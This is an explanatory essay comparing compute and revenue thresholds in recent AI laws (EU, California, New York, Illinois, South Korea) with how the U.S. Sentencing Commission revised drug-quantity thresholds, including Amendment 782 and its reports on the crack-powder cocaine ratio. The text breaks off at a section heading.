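# How independent expert bodies get legal thresholds revised, from drug sentencing to AI compute and capability limits

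## Thresholds in law and the bodies that can revise them

A threshold is a number in a law or rule above which a duty or penalty applies. Drug statutes prescribe longer sentences above a certain number of grams, and since 2023 governments have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that apply to a developer only if training its model took more than a certain amount of computation. Legislators choose these numbers based on what they know at the time. Some are wrong from the start and others become wrong later, but legislatures seldom want to reopen an argument that was hard to settle. Partly for that reason, governments set up standing expert bodies, such as commissions, panels and committees, that gather evidence and either advise on rules or make them. Whether such a body can get a number changed depends on what it finds and on what happens if legislators do nothing with its findings.

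### Why the law settles for a number

Drafters of drug statutes care about how culpable an offender is, but culpability can't be measured directly, so they use drug weight, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. A weight threshold lets people work out in advance whether the law applies to them, and officials can check it easily without having to judge anyone's character or predict the future.

California's 2025 AI statute sets goals for its definitions that are nearly the same as these advantages. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend updates to the law's definitions. It must aim for definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify.

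A threshold that uses drug weight as a proxy for culpability produces errors in both directions. A courier who carries a kilogram across town for a flat fee can land above the line, while the organiser who never handles more than a few grams stays below it. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches cases it should not and underinclusive when it misses cases it should catch. Moving the threshold mostly swaps one error for the other. Reducing both at once requires a better proxy, and better proxies tend to be harder to measure.

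### Thresholds for AI models

The AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. Training is the stage in which a computer uses a large body of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal fractions. FLOP measures a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

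Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand such chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about the same time to reach 10^26. Real chips run below their rated speed, so they would take longer.

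A compute threshold is stated in training compute, and a capability threshold is stated as what a model can do, judged by tests. The European Union's AI Act contains both. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as carrying "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission's questions and answers on the Act explain that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The compute figure is therefore a proxy for capabilities that could, in principle, be tested directly. Direct testing needs a finished model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts.

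Three American states and South Korea have set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes. New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law adds a compulsory yearly audit by an outside party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

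All three states add a second threshold, based on revenue. A "frontier developer" is one over the compute line, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Like compute, revenue is a proxy, in this case for the ability to afford the heavier duties. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original act instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature replaced that test with revenue before the law had applied to anyone.

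South Korea combines its compute threshold with two other conditions. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a wide and significant impact on fundamental rights.

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission; Heim and Koessler |
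| California | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Over $500 million revenue: also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | AGORA |
| New York (from 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Over $500 million revenue: also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
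| Illinois (from 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration. Over $500 million revenue: also a yearly independent audit | Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus the two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a risk-management system, report the results to the science minister | Shin & Kim |

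Korea's rule has so far been less strict in practice than its row in the table suggests. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law came into force in January 2026, the government believed no model anywhere met all the conditions. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate or fine anyone only in exceptional cases. In late August, the software trade association BSA (2026) was still commenting on a draft of the notice that will set out how developers should carry out the safety duty.

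Compute thresholds lead to both errors described above, since they may cover harmless models and can miss dangerous ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery tool, as an example of a dangerous model below the threshold. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to address such cases by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

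The errors also grow with time, because the same number of FLOP produces more capability each year. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, and more developers cross any given threshold. Two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with over 200 by the time the article appeared.

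These changes call for opposite adjustments. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while a growing number of developers with modest resources above the threshold is a reason to raise it, as is any discovery that the models already covered pose little risk. A legislature therefore can't settle the threshold with a formula written into law once, and somebody has to keep reviewing it.

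### Two kinds of evidence

A legal threshold can be flawed in two different ways. It rests on premises, which are factual assumptions that evidence can confirm or refute, and one of them may be false. Or the threshold may have a disparate effect, meaning that its burden falls much more heavily on one group than on another whose conduct or risk is similar. People often confuse these two problems.

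Suppose a city makes every restaurant with an oven above 50 kilowatts pay for a yearly fire inspection. The city council assumes that restaurants with big ovens have more fires.

If ten years of records showed two fires per hundred restaurants both above and below the line, the premise would be false. But if about one restaurant in ten had a big oven, whatever the neighbourhood or cuisine, the rule would be a pointless burden that fell equally on every group.

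The records might instead show six fires per hundred above the line and two below, in which case the premise is true. But pizzerias and grill houses have fires equally often, at five per hundred. Nine in ten pizzerias own a big oven because they need one to bake pizza, while only one in ten grill houses does, because their fire risk comes from the open flame. Pizzeria owners therefore pay nine times as often as grill owners, who are just as likely to have a fire, so the line has a disparate effect even though the premise is true.

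The repairs differ too. In the city with the false premise, changing the number of kilowatts won't help, so the council should drop the rule or find another proxy. In the city of pizzerias, the council could add a test for open flames or decide that a rule that works on average is good enough. No one can refute that decision with fire records, because it is a judgment about fairness. A body that proves a rule has disparate effects must therefore still persuade the rule's makers that it is unfair. Sometimes a body can present evidence of both a false premise and disparate effects, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission did against the cocaine quantity ratio, the weight of powder cocaine that brings the same penalty as one unit of crack.

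To test its premise, the city needs records of fires in ovens below 50 kilowatts, but it will have few if inspectors visit only the bigger ovens. California's AI law has the same problem. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving models above 10^26 operations, but under the text in AGORA, the state only encourages them to report incidents involving their other models. After a few years, California will have records on the models it already covers but little on those that might show the threshold is in the wrong place. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

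### Four powers over a number

If the city has a fire panel that has studied the records and wants the 50-kilowatt rule changed, the panel's options depend on which of four powers it has.

1. It may publish advice. The council can act on the report or leave it in a drawer. California's Department of Technology has this power over the 10^26 figure: it must send recommendations to the legislature by the start of 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature need not respond.
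2. It may publish advice that officials must answer. The council can still keep its 50 kilowatts, but it has to give reasons in public, and critics (in some systems judges) can then pick the reasons apart.
3. It may make a change that takes effect unless the legislature blocks it within a waiting period. The Sentencing Commission amends its sentencing guidelines in this way.
4. It may make the rule outright. The 2023 executive order handed a power of this kind to a cabinet member and not to an expert panel: the Secretary of Commerce could update the order's compute threshold as needed.

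The most important difference is between the second power and the third. If the council does nothing, the old number stays in force under the first two powers, but the new one takes effect under the third. Legislatures don't act on most issues, so this default matters much more than how well the panel writes.

A body can have different powers over different thresholds. The Sentencing Commission can amend its own guidelines, but it can only advise on mandatory minimums, the lowest sentences a statute allows. Bodies that aren't made up of experts can hold these powers too. The European Commission, an executive body, can amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The strongest power may not always be the best one to have, because a body that writes the rule itself attracts lobbying, and a new government may take the power away, as happened to the Secretary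 of Commerce.

A fixed schedule for reviews helps, whatever powers the reviewing body has. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. Every agency surveyed said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements in its rules at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval to follow.

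### What "independent" can mean

Governments often call such bodies independent, but the word can mean several things. It can refer to who picks the members, and whether one party can pick them all. It can also refer to tenure, since members who serve fixed terms and cannot lose their seats over an unwelcome report will write different reports from members who can. Sometimes it means very little. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency but "independent of the Department of Technology", a phrase that describes only the board's place on an organisation chart.

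The New York office that will run the state's AI law is not independent by rank, because it sits within the Department of Financial Services and reports to the department's head. But under the New York State Senate text, large developers must cover the cost of administering the law, in proportionate shares that the department sets. This gives the office some protection from a legislature that wants to cut its funding, though its budget then comes from the companies it oversees.

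Access to data also matters, and it gets less attention than it should. A body that collects its own evidence can find things nobody asked it to look for. The New York office will receive incident reports itself and may recommend changes to the law in the same yearly report that summarises them. California gives these two jobs to different agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, may pass them to other state agencies, and must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary. The Department of Technology, which must say whether 10^26 is still the right threshold, asked the public for evidence through an online form and said it would review only submissions received before 1 June 2026.

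## How the U.S. Sentencing Commission turns findings into rules

The U.S. Sentencing Commission collects the records, studies them and revises the thresholds itself, work that California splits between two agencies. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, had proposed such a body because he thought sentences would vary less if every judge worked from the same national norms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*. Congress set up the commission in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 and told it to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts.

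A guideline gives an offence a level between 1 and 43. The judge adjusts the level for the facts of the case, then finds the sentencing range, in months, in a table that combines the level with one of six categories of criminal record. For drug trafficking, the starting level comes mainly from the Drug Quantity Table, where each row sets a weight threshold. For example, a dealer responsible for 99 grams of heroin starts two levels below one responsible for 100 grams.

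### Members, staff and records

Under the U.S. Code (2011), the commission is an independent body in the judicial branch with seven voting members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. At least three must be federal judges, and no more than four may belong to the same party. They serve six-year terms, and the President can remove them only for neglect of duty, malfeasance or other good cause. The Attorney General, or someone the Attorney General picks, is a nonvoting member. In 2003 Congress replaced the minimum of three judges with a maximum of three, and in 2008 it restored the minimum.

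A guideline amendment needs four votes, however many seats are vacant. A party that holds four seats can therefore pass an amendment alone, but only if all four of its members vote for it.

The chair and three vice chairs work full-time and the other three members part-time, and a permanent staff does much of the analysis. The U.S. Code's *Powers of the Commission* allows the commission to run a research programme, hold hearings, call witnesses, and publish data on the sentences judges impose and how well those sentences work.

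The courts supply the commission with case data. The U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* requires the chief judge of each district to ensure that the commission receives a report on every criminal case within 30 days of judgment. The report covers the offence, the sentence, and the defendant's age, race and sex. It comes with the judge's written reasons, the indictment, any plea agreement, and the presentence report, which is a probation officer's investigation of the defendant and the crime.

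These records include cases on both sides of every drug threshold, something California's incident reports will not do for AI thresholds. A researcher can compare people sentenced for 90 grams with people sentenced for 110, or check whether one racial group is sentenced above a threshold more often, without requesting new data. The records leave out people who were not convicted, so they are a much better guide to punishment than to the drug trade.

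### From a finding to an amendment

The statute requires the commission to review and revise its guidelines "periodically", in light of the comments and data it receives, but sets no interval. It also requires the Justice Department's criminal division, the federal public defenders, the probation system, the Bureau of Prisons and the federal judges' Judicial Conference to send the commission a written report at least once a year, suggesting any changes they think it should make.

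If the commission decides to act, it publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comment, as federal agencies do for ordinary regulations. It must send the finished amendment and its reasons to Congress by 1 May. The amendment takes effect on a date the commission picks, at least 180 days after submission and no later than 1 November, unless Congress passes a law modifying or rejecting it.

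Blocking an amendment requires an Act of Congress, which needs the approval of both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A committee chair who opposes an amendment therefore can't stop it by declining to act. Congress has still blocked amendments, including those on crack cocaine and money laundering in October 1995.

### What only Congress can change

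The commission can't amend mandatory minimums, and its guidelines have to be consistent with them. If it thinks a minimum starts at the wrong drug weight, it can only recommend that Congress change the threshold.

The drug weights in federal law can limit the sentences that the guidelines recommend. Trafficking 100 grams of heroin, for example, carries a minimum of five years, whatever the guidelines recommend. When a guideline range starts below the minimum and ends above it, the minimum becomes the bottom of the range. In an example from the Federal Register (2014), a defendant with a range of 108 to 135 months faces a ten-year minimum, so the range becomes 120 to 135 months. If the whole range lies below the minimum, the minimum replaces it.

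Drug defendants can get a sentence below the mandatory minimum in two main ways. Prosecutors can ask the judge for a lower sentence for a defendant who helped them pursue someone else. Under the "safety valve", which Congress added in 1994, certain non-violent drug defendants are exempt from the minimum if they tell the government everything they know about the offence. Anyone else facing a five-year minimum would still get five years even if the commission cut the heroin guideline to a month.

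Defendants challenged this arrangement soon after the guidelines took effect. John Mistretta, convicted in a cocaine conspiracy, argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power and drawn judges into politics. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments 8–1. Congress may delegate if it provides an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court thought that the 1984 act, with its stated goals and detailed instructions, far exceeded that requirement. In dissent, Justice Scalia called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" and objected that its only job was to make law.

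*United States v. Booker* (2005) left the commission in place but weakened its guidelines. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack. The judge then found, under a lower standard of proof, that he had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. The judge sentenced him to 30 years; without those findings, the guidelines would have allowed just under 22 at most. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not raise a binding range based on facts that no jury had found, and it remedied this by making the guidelines advisory.

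Since *Booker*, judges must still calculate the guideline range and consider it, but they can go outside it if they give reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) describes the guidelines as the starting point for every federal sentence. The weights that the commission controls are therefore advisory, unlike those that Congress controls, which bind judges.

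### One amendment from start to finish

In 2014 the commission lowered the offence levels for most drug trafficking by two, whatever the drug. This change, Amendment 782 (often called "Drugs Minus Two"), rested largely on one premise, which the commission had adopted in the 1980s and was later able to test.

When Congress created the modern mandatory minimum sentences for drug offenses in 1986, the commission set its guideline ranges slightly above them. It assigned the drug weight that triggers the five-year (60-month) minimum to level 26, which means 63 to 78 months for someone with little or no criminal record. It assigned the weight that triggers the ten-year (120-month) minimum to level 32, which means 121 to 151 months. The commission said the margin left room to reward defendants who pleaded guilty or cooperated. If so, a smaller margin would lead to fewer guilty pleas.

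Amendment 782 assigned the drug weights that trigger the two mandatory minimum sentences to levels 24 and 30. Those levels carry ranges of 51 to 63 months and 97 to 121 months, so each mandatory minimum now fell inside its range. The dates below come from the Federal Register and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reducing the Drug Quantity Table by Two Levels*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2013 | The commission selects its priorities for the year |
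| 9 January 2014 | Staff present data on drug sentences at a public meeting |
| 17 January | The proposal appears in the Federal Register |
| 13 March | The Attorney General, the head of the Bureau of Prisons, defence lawyers and others testify |
| 10 April | The members vote unanimously for the amendment |
| 30 April | The commission sends it to Congress |
| 10 June | Witnesses testify on whether people already in prison should benefit |
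| 18 July | The members vote unanimously that they should |
| 1 November 2014 | The amendment takes effect and courts may start ruling on prisoners' motions |
| 1 November 2015 | The first reductions for prisoners may take effect |

The commission could test its premise against an earlier change. In 2007 it had cut the offense levels for crack by two, which for a few years gave crack defendants the same margin it now wanted for all drug defendants. The share of crack defendants who pleaded guilty was 93.1% in the year before that change, then 95.2% and 94.0% in the next two years. The share who earned a reduction by helping prosecutors went from 27.8% to 25.3% and then 25.6%. The commission concluded that a smaller margin would not make defendants less willing to plead guilty or cooperate. The plea rates support this conclusion well, but the cooperation rate fell, and the cause can't be determined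 without a comparison group.

It also noted that among drug defendants charged with a mandatory minimum, 99.6% of those who qualified for the safety valve pleaded guilty, compared with 93.9% of those who didn't. This is weaker evidence, because defendants have to tell the government everything to qualify, and people who intend to go to trial seldom do that.

The commission also based the amendment on changes to the guideline and on prison overcrowding. Apart from drug weight, the original 1987 trafficking guideline adjusted the offense level only for possessing a weapon. By 2014 it had fourteen adjustments that raised the level and three that lowered it, so the commission thought it could rely less on weight as a "proxy for culpability". Federal prisons were 32% over capacity. Drug traffickers made up about half of the inmates, and prisons took up more than a quarter of the Justice Department's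 budget. The 1984 act requires the commission to write guidelines that keep the prison population within capacity, so overcrowding was a legal ground for the amendment as well as a political one.

Using the records of 24,968 people sentenced in fiscal year 2012, staff estimated that the amendment would change the sentences of 69.9% of drug traffickers, cut their average sentence from 62 months to 51, and reduce the prison population by about 6,500 after five years.

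Some defendants could gain much less than this average suggests. For someone with no record who was caught with exactly the drug weight that triggers the five-year minimum, the guideline range dropped from 63–78 months to 51–63. But the statute still required at least 60 months unless an exception applied, so the bottom of the range fell by only three months.

### Prisoners already serving their sentences

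Whenever the commission lowers a range, the law requires it to specify whether and how far people already in prison may benefit. The commission had evidence on this question from its own follow-up of prisoners released early under the 2007 crack amendment. In May 2014, between the commission's two votes, *Recidivism Among Offenders Receiving Retroactive Sentence Reductions* (Hunt and Peterson, 2014) reported no statistically significant difference between these prisoners' reoffending and that of people who had served full terms, after either two years or five.

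The Federal Register's *Sentencing Guidelines for the United States Courts* (2014) estimates that 46,000 prisoners might benefit. The commission delayed all releases by a year to give courts time to examine each case and prisoners time to pass through halfway houses. Congress had no waiting period in which to block this decision, because the list of retroactive amendments is a policy statement, and the 1 May deadline and 180-day waiting period apply only to guidelines. The commission could therefore vote in July and have the rule in force by November.

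By the end of September 2020, courts had decided 50,998 motions for shorter sentences under the 2014 drug guidelines amendment and granted 31,908 of them (62.6%), according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2014 Drug Guidelines Amendment Retroactivity Data Report* (2021). The average sentence in the granted cases fell from 146 months to 121. When judges denied motions, they cited a mandatory minimum, which the commission cannot change, 3,243 times. That was nearly six times as often as they cited the need to protect the public (555 times).

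*Retroactivity & Recidivism* (Hunt, Rutter and Kostyshak, 2020) then examined whether the early releases had led to more crime. It compared 7,121 people released an average of 37 months early with 7,132 who had served full sentences and left shortly before the reductions began. The groups were matched on drug type, criminal record, education, sex, race and age. Over three years, 27.9% of the early group and 30.5% of the other group reoffended, a measure that included new arrests and breaches of supervision as well as convictions. The difference was not statistically significant after accounting for other characteristics of the offenders and their crimes.

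The study does not prove that shortening every offender's sentence would be safe. Most repeat offenders whom the law classes as career offenders were ineligible, and judges had to weigh the danger to the public before granting any motion. Hunt and colleagues suggest that this screening may explain part of the result. Still, the commission had used its crack study to justify the 2014 amendment, and it now had a larger study to support the next one.

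### Drug quantities in the 2025 and 2026 cycles

Filter's *Feds Take Small Steps Away From Life Sentences for Street-Level Drug Selling* (2025) reports that the amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025 put less emphasis on drug quantity and more on a person's role in the supply chain. They address cases like that of a courier who carries a kilogram for a flat fee. The commission kept drug weight as a proxy for culpability but gave judges more room to correct for its errors.

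The commission has had less success with methamphetamine, where the table treats a gram of the pure drug as far more serious than a gram of a mixture. The old assumption was that sellers of purer drugs were closer to the source. Most methamphetamine is now extremely pure, as Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* notes, so courts can no longer infer much about a seller's rank from purity. The commission proposed a change in the 2025 cycle but never voted on it. For 2026, it again proposed dropping the distinction.

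The drug amendment that the U.S. Sentencing Commission took up in April 2026 concerned fentanyl. Congress had passed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the most tightly controlled class of drugs, and the commission set quantity thresholds for them. According to commission data in *Drug Offenses* (2026), courts had already treated these substances as fentanyl analogues when sentencing most people convicted over them before the act. An analogue reaches a given offense level at a quarter of the weight required for fentanyl.

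Criminal Legal News' *2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) accuses the commission of "obediently translating" Congress's penalties into guidelines whose burden falls on people at the bottom of the drug trade, though it concedes that defendants may rebut the presumption that the high levels apply to them. The criticism has some force, because the commission used the data to fit its table to a choice Congress had already made, and nobody tested whether that choice was sound. The commission sent the amendment to Congress on 30 April 2026, and it will take effect on 1 November unless Congress intervenes, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Submission of 2026 Amendments to Congress* (2026).

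The same package also adjusts the guidelines for inflation. This will materially lower the sentencing range for many white-collar defendants, according to Mondaq's *The Inflation Adjustment*. It is an easier revision than changing drug weights because a price index shows how much inflation has eroded a dollar threshold, and no similar index exists for drug weights.

### Minnesota and North Carolina

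Several states also have sentencing commissions. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of possible models for overseeing AI, names Minnesota's and North Carolina's alongside the federal one.

Minnesota's sentencing guidelines date from 1980. Judges may depart from the recommended sentence if they give reasons, and the state's sentencing commission counts the departures by offence. Frequent departures below the range for one crime suggest that the range is too high. Judges often went below it for the most serious drug offences, and in 2016 the legislature raised the weight of cocaine or methamphetamine that makes a sale a first-degree crime from 10 grams to 17. Departures are imperfect evidence, however, because prosecutors agree to many of them in plea bargains, and a bargain may reflect a weak case more than a bad guideline. Like its federal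 counterpart, Minnesota's commission can change its sentencing grid unless the legislature passes a law to stop it.

North Carolina's commission can only advise. The legislature wrote the sentencing grid into a statute that has been in force since 1994. Judges have little room to depart from the grid, so the commission learns almost nothing from departures and relies on forecasts instead. When a legislator proposes a new crime or a longer sentence, the commission reports whether the bill fits the state's ranking of offences and estimates how many prison beds it would require. Legislators can ignore the estimate, but they see it before they vote.

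### Empty seats, missing records and unwritten rules

From January 2019 to August 2022, the U.S. Sentencing Commission could not amend its guidelines because it had too few members to cast the four votes an amendment requires. Its *2020 Annual Report* describes a year in which it had two voting members for most of the time, until one of their terms expired. The commission still had a quorum, which by statute is a majority of the members serving, though people usually say it lost one. The remaining members could meet and publish research, including the study of the 2014 releases.

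Congress widened the safety valve in December 2018, but the guidelines did not catch up until November 2023 because the President and the Senate had left seats on the commission empty. The commission still had its legal powers, but it could not pass amendments, so the rule that lets them take effect when Congress does nothing was no help.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's monitoring is also less complete than the 30-day rule suggests, because it depends on what courts record and send. The Commission warns in its data on the 2014 amendment that some districts may not have reported every denial. Colorado appears to have granted all 159 of its motions, while southern California granted 36.5%. Judges in the two districts may have differed that much, or Colorado's denials may never have reached the Commission. Courts also gave no reason for denying a motion in 2,418 instances.

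Astrachan and colleagues argue that openness should be built into an institution's structure, not left to its culture. The commission meets this standard only in part. The law requires public comment on guidelines and a public record of each member's final vote, but the federal open-meetings and freedom-of-information laws don't cover the commission because it belongs to the judicial branch. The public meeting on priorities, the staff's data presentation and the hearing on retroactivity in 2014 all came from the commission's own rules and habits, which a later majority could change.

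## What the cocaine reports found about premises and effects

The dispute over cocaine sentencing was the hardest test of the commission's records. Between 1995 and 2007 the commission sent Congress four reports on the quantity ratio between powder and crack. Crack is powder cocaine boiled with baking soda and water and dried into small lumps for smoking. It contains the same active ingredient as powder, but the law treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder. Congress had given reasons for this that the commission could check, and most of the people serving the longer sentences for crack were black.

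### The 1986 thresholds and the reasons for them

Under the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, trafficking in 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine carried a minimum of five years in prison. The ten-year minimum started at 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. The U.S. Sentencing Commission then used the same 100-to-1 ratio in the rest of its cocaine guidelines.

Nobody in Congress explained why the ratio should be 100 to 1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission went through the legislative record and found several bills with a ratio of 20 to 1, including one from the Reagan administration. The original House bill had 50 to 1, and the Senate raised that to 100 to 1. Members started work on the penalties in August 1986, skipped committee hearings on them, and had a finished act by the end of October. Much of the urgency came from the death of Len Bias, a college basketball star, that June.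 Newspapers reported that he had probably died from smoking cocaine, although another player testified a year later that he had snorted powder. Bias's name came up 11 times at a Senate hearing on crack.

From floor speeches, the commission pieced together five premises about crack:

- It was extraordinarily addictive.
- Its use and sale led to more violence and other crime than other drugs did.
- It did exceptional physical harm.
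- Young people were especially prone to use it.
- It was so cheap, potent and easy to make that its use was spreading widely.

A sixth premise, which applied to every drug in the act, was that weight would identify the traffickers each minimum was meant for. The ten-year minimum was for "major" traffickers, whom a House subcommittee described as manufacturers and heads of organisations. The five-year minimum was for "serious" traffickers, who managed the retail trade. After its staff consulted drug agents and prosecutors, the subcommittee set the crack thresholds at 20 grams for the five-year minimum and 100 grams for the ten-year minimum. The Senate's figures were 5 and 50 grams.

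The commission wasn't entirely consistent about the third premise. In 1995 it wrote that members of Congress had worried about psychosis and death in 1986 and had not widely discussed harm to unborn children until 1988. In 2002 it listed harm to unborn children among the reasons for the 1986 ratio. Reviewers have to establish a law's premises before they can test them, and this is harder when a legislature acts quickly and records little of its reasoning.

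### How the commission tested them

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 1995 *Report on Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* drew on a database with more than 260 variables on each federal sentence. The data covered 9,925 cocaine offenders sentenced in fiscal year 1993. To learn what defendants did in the drug trade, which sentences don't show, staff also took a random 5% sample of drug cases from the year before and coded each defendant's function, from courier to importer. The report also drew on a review of published research and a public hearing.

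For its second report, in 1997, the U.S. Sentencing Commission asked the Drug Enforcement Administration and three other federal agencies which weights were typical of a mid-level dealer. The 2002 report was based on a new study of people sentenced in fiscal year 2000, a review of newer medical research and three hearings. By then, all the commission's members were new, so the people who condemned the ratio in 2002 weren't defending their own earlier work. The fourth report, in 2007, updated the figures.

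The sentencing records cover only people who were convicted, and the thresholds affect who those people are because prosecutors consider them when deciding which cases to bring in federal court. In 2000, only 8% of federal crack cases involved less than 5 grams, and cases clustered at the weights that trigger the two minimum sentences.

### Addiction

Congress was partly right about addiction. The faster the body absorbs cocaine, the more intense and shorter the high, and the greater the risk of dependence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explained in 1995 that smoking crack and injecting powder both take effect within about four minutes, while snorting powder takes 20 to 40. The risk depends on how people take the drug, and its form is a rough proxy for that, because users can only smoke crack but can snort or inject powder.

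The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Findings, Discussion, and Recommendations*, the last chapter of its 2002 report, puts the share of powder cocaine users who inject the drug at 2.8%. The typical crack user thus ran a higher risk of addiction than the typical powder user, though nobody could measure how much higher. The commission judged that this difference could not by itself justify the 100-to-1 ratio. It also pointed out that a medical article the Justice Department had relied on heavily to defend the ratio called it excessive and proposed 2 or perhaps 3 to 1.

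### Violence and other crime

Courts found that 27.9% of crack offenders sentenced in 1993 had possessed a weapon, compared with 15.1% of powder offenders. Researchers told the commission that the violence around crack came from sellers fighting over a new market. The commission found no sign that crack drove its users to crime more than powder did. It had figures on crack users who turned to theft and prostitution to pay for the drug, but no study that compared them with powder users.

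In 2000, 74.5% of crack offenders had no weapon involvement and 2.3% used a weapon. 7.9% of crack cases involved an injury. The commission concluded that the ratio punished every crack offender for what a small minority had done, and did not punish that minority more heavily.

The commission also wrote that the violence had "abated considerably", but its weapon figures don't show a decline. In 2000, at least one participant had a weapon in 35.2% of crack cases. The 1993 figure was 27.9%, which also included weapons carried by a defendant's companions but counted only weapons for which a court had added punishment. Because of this difference, the two figures can't establish a rise either. The better argument is that in both years most crack offenders had no weapon.

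Crack offenders had worse criminal records than powder offenders. In 1993, 44.8% of crack offenders were in the lowest of the six criminal history categories, compared with 64.4% of powder offenders. But Congress set the ratio before the sentencing guidelines existed, and the guidelines then lengthened sentences for weapons and past convictions. To the extent that Congress had based the ratio on these factors, the law punished offenders for them twice.

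### Physical harm and unborn children

The commission could conclude very little about psychosis and death, because hospitals and medical examiners recorded at most how people took cocaine, not whether it was crack or powder. Smoking accounted for about twice as many emergency visits as injection but about a third as many deaths, though no one had recorded the method in 70% of the deaths.

Medical opinion changed most on harm to unborn children. In 1995 the commission could not compare the harm from crack and powder cocaine, because a test on a mother or newborn detects cocaine without showing which form the mother used. It suspected that crack did more harm, since crack users tend to binge, but found no research documenting this. By 2002 Deborah Frank, a doctor, had testified to the commission that the two forms leave identical traces in a newborn. The harm was also smaller than people had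 feared in the 1980s. It was similar to the harm from smoking tobacco during pregnancy and less severe than the harm from drinking alcohol.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission decided that this premise justified no difference in punishment, and it repeated the finding in its *2007 Report to the Congress*. Crack and powder leave identical traces, but that does not rule out a possibility the commission raised in 1995, that pregnant women who smoke crack take more cocaine than those who snort powder.

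### Young users and cheap doses

The early data on young people were mixed. In a 1991 household survey, powder was more popular than crack in every age group. But among people who had used cocaine in the past year, 26.7% of 12- to 17-year-olds had used crack, compared with 13.0% of those aged 18 to 25. Later surveys were clearer. From 1987 to 2000, on average less than 1% of high school seniors had used crack in the past month, about half the figure for powder. In 2000, 0.5% of federal crack offences involved selling to a minor, and 4.2% involved a minor as a participant.

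The commission accepted that crack was cheap. A dose cost $5 to $20, whereas dealers usually sold powder by the gram, for $65 to $100.

### Serious traffickers

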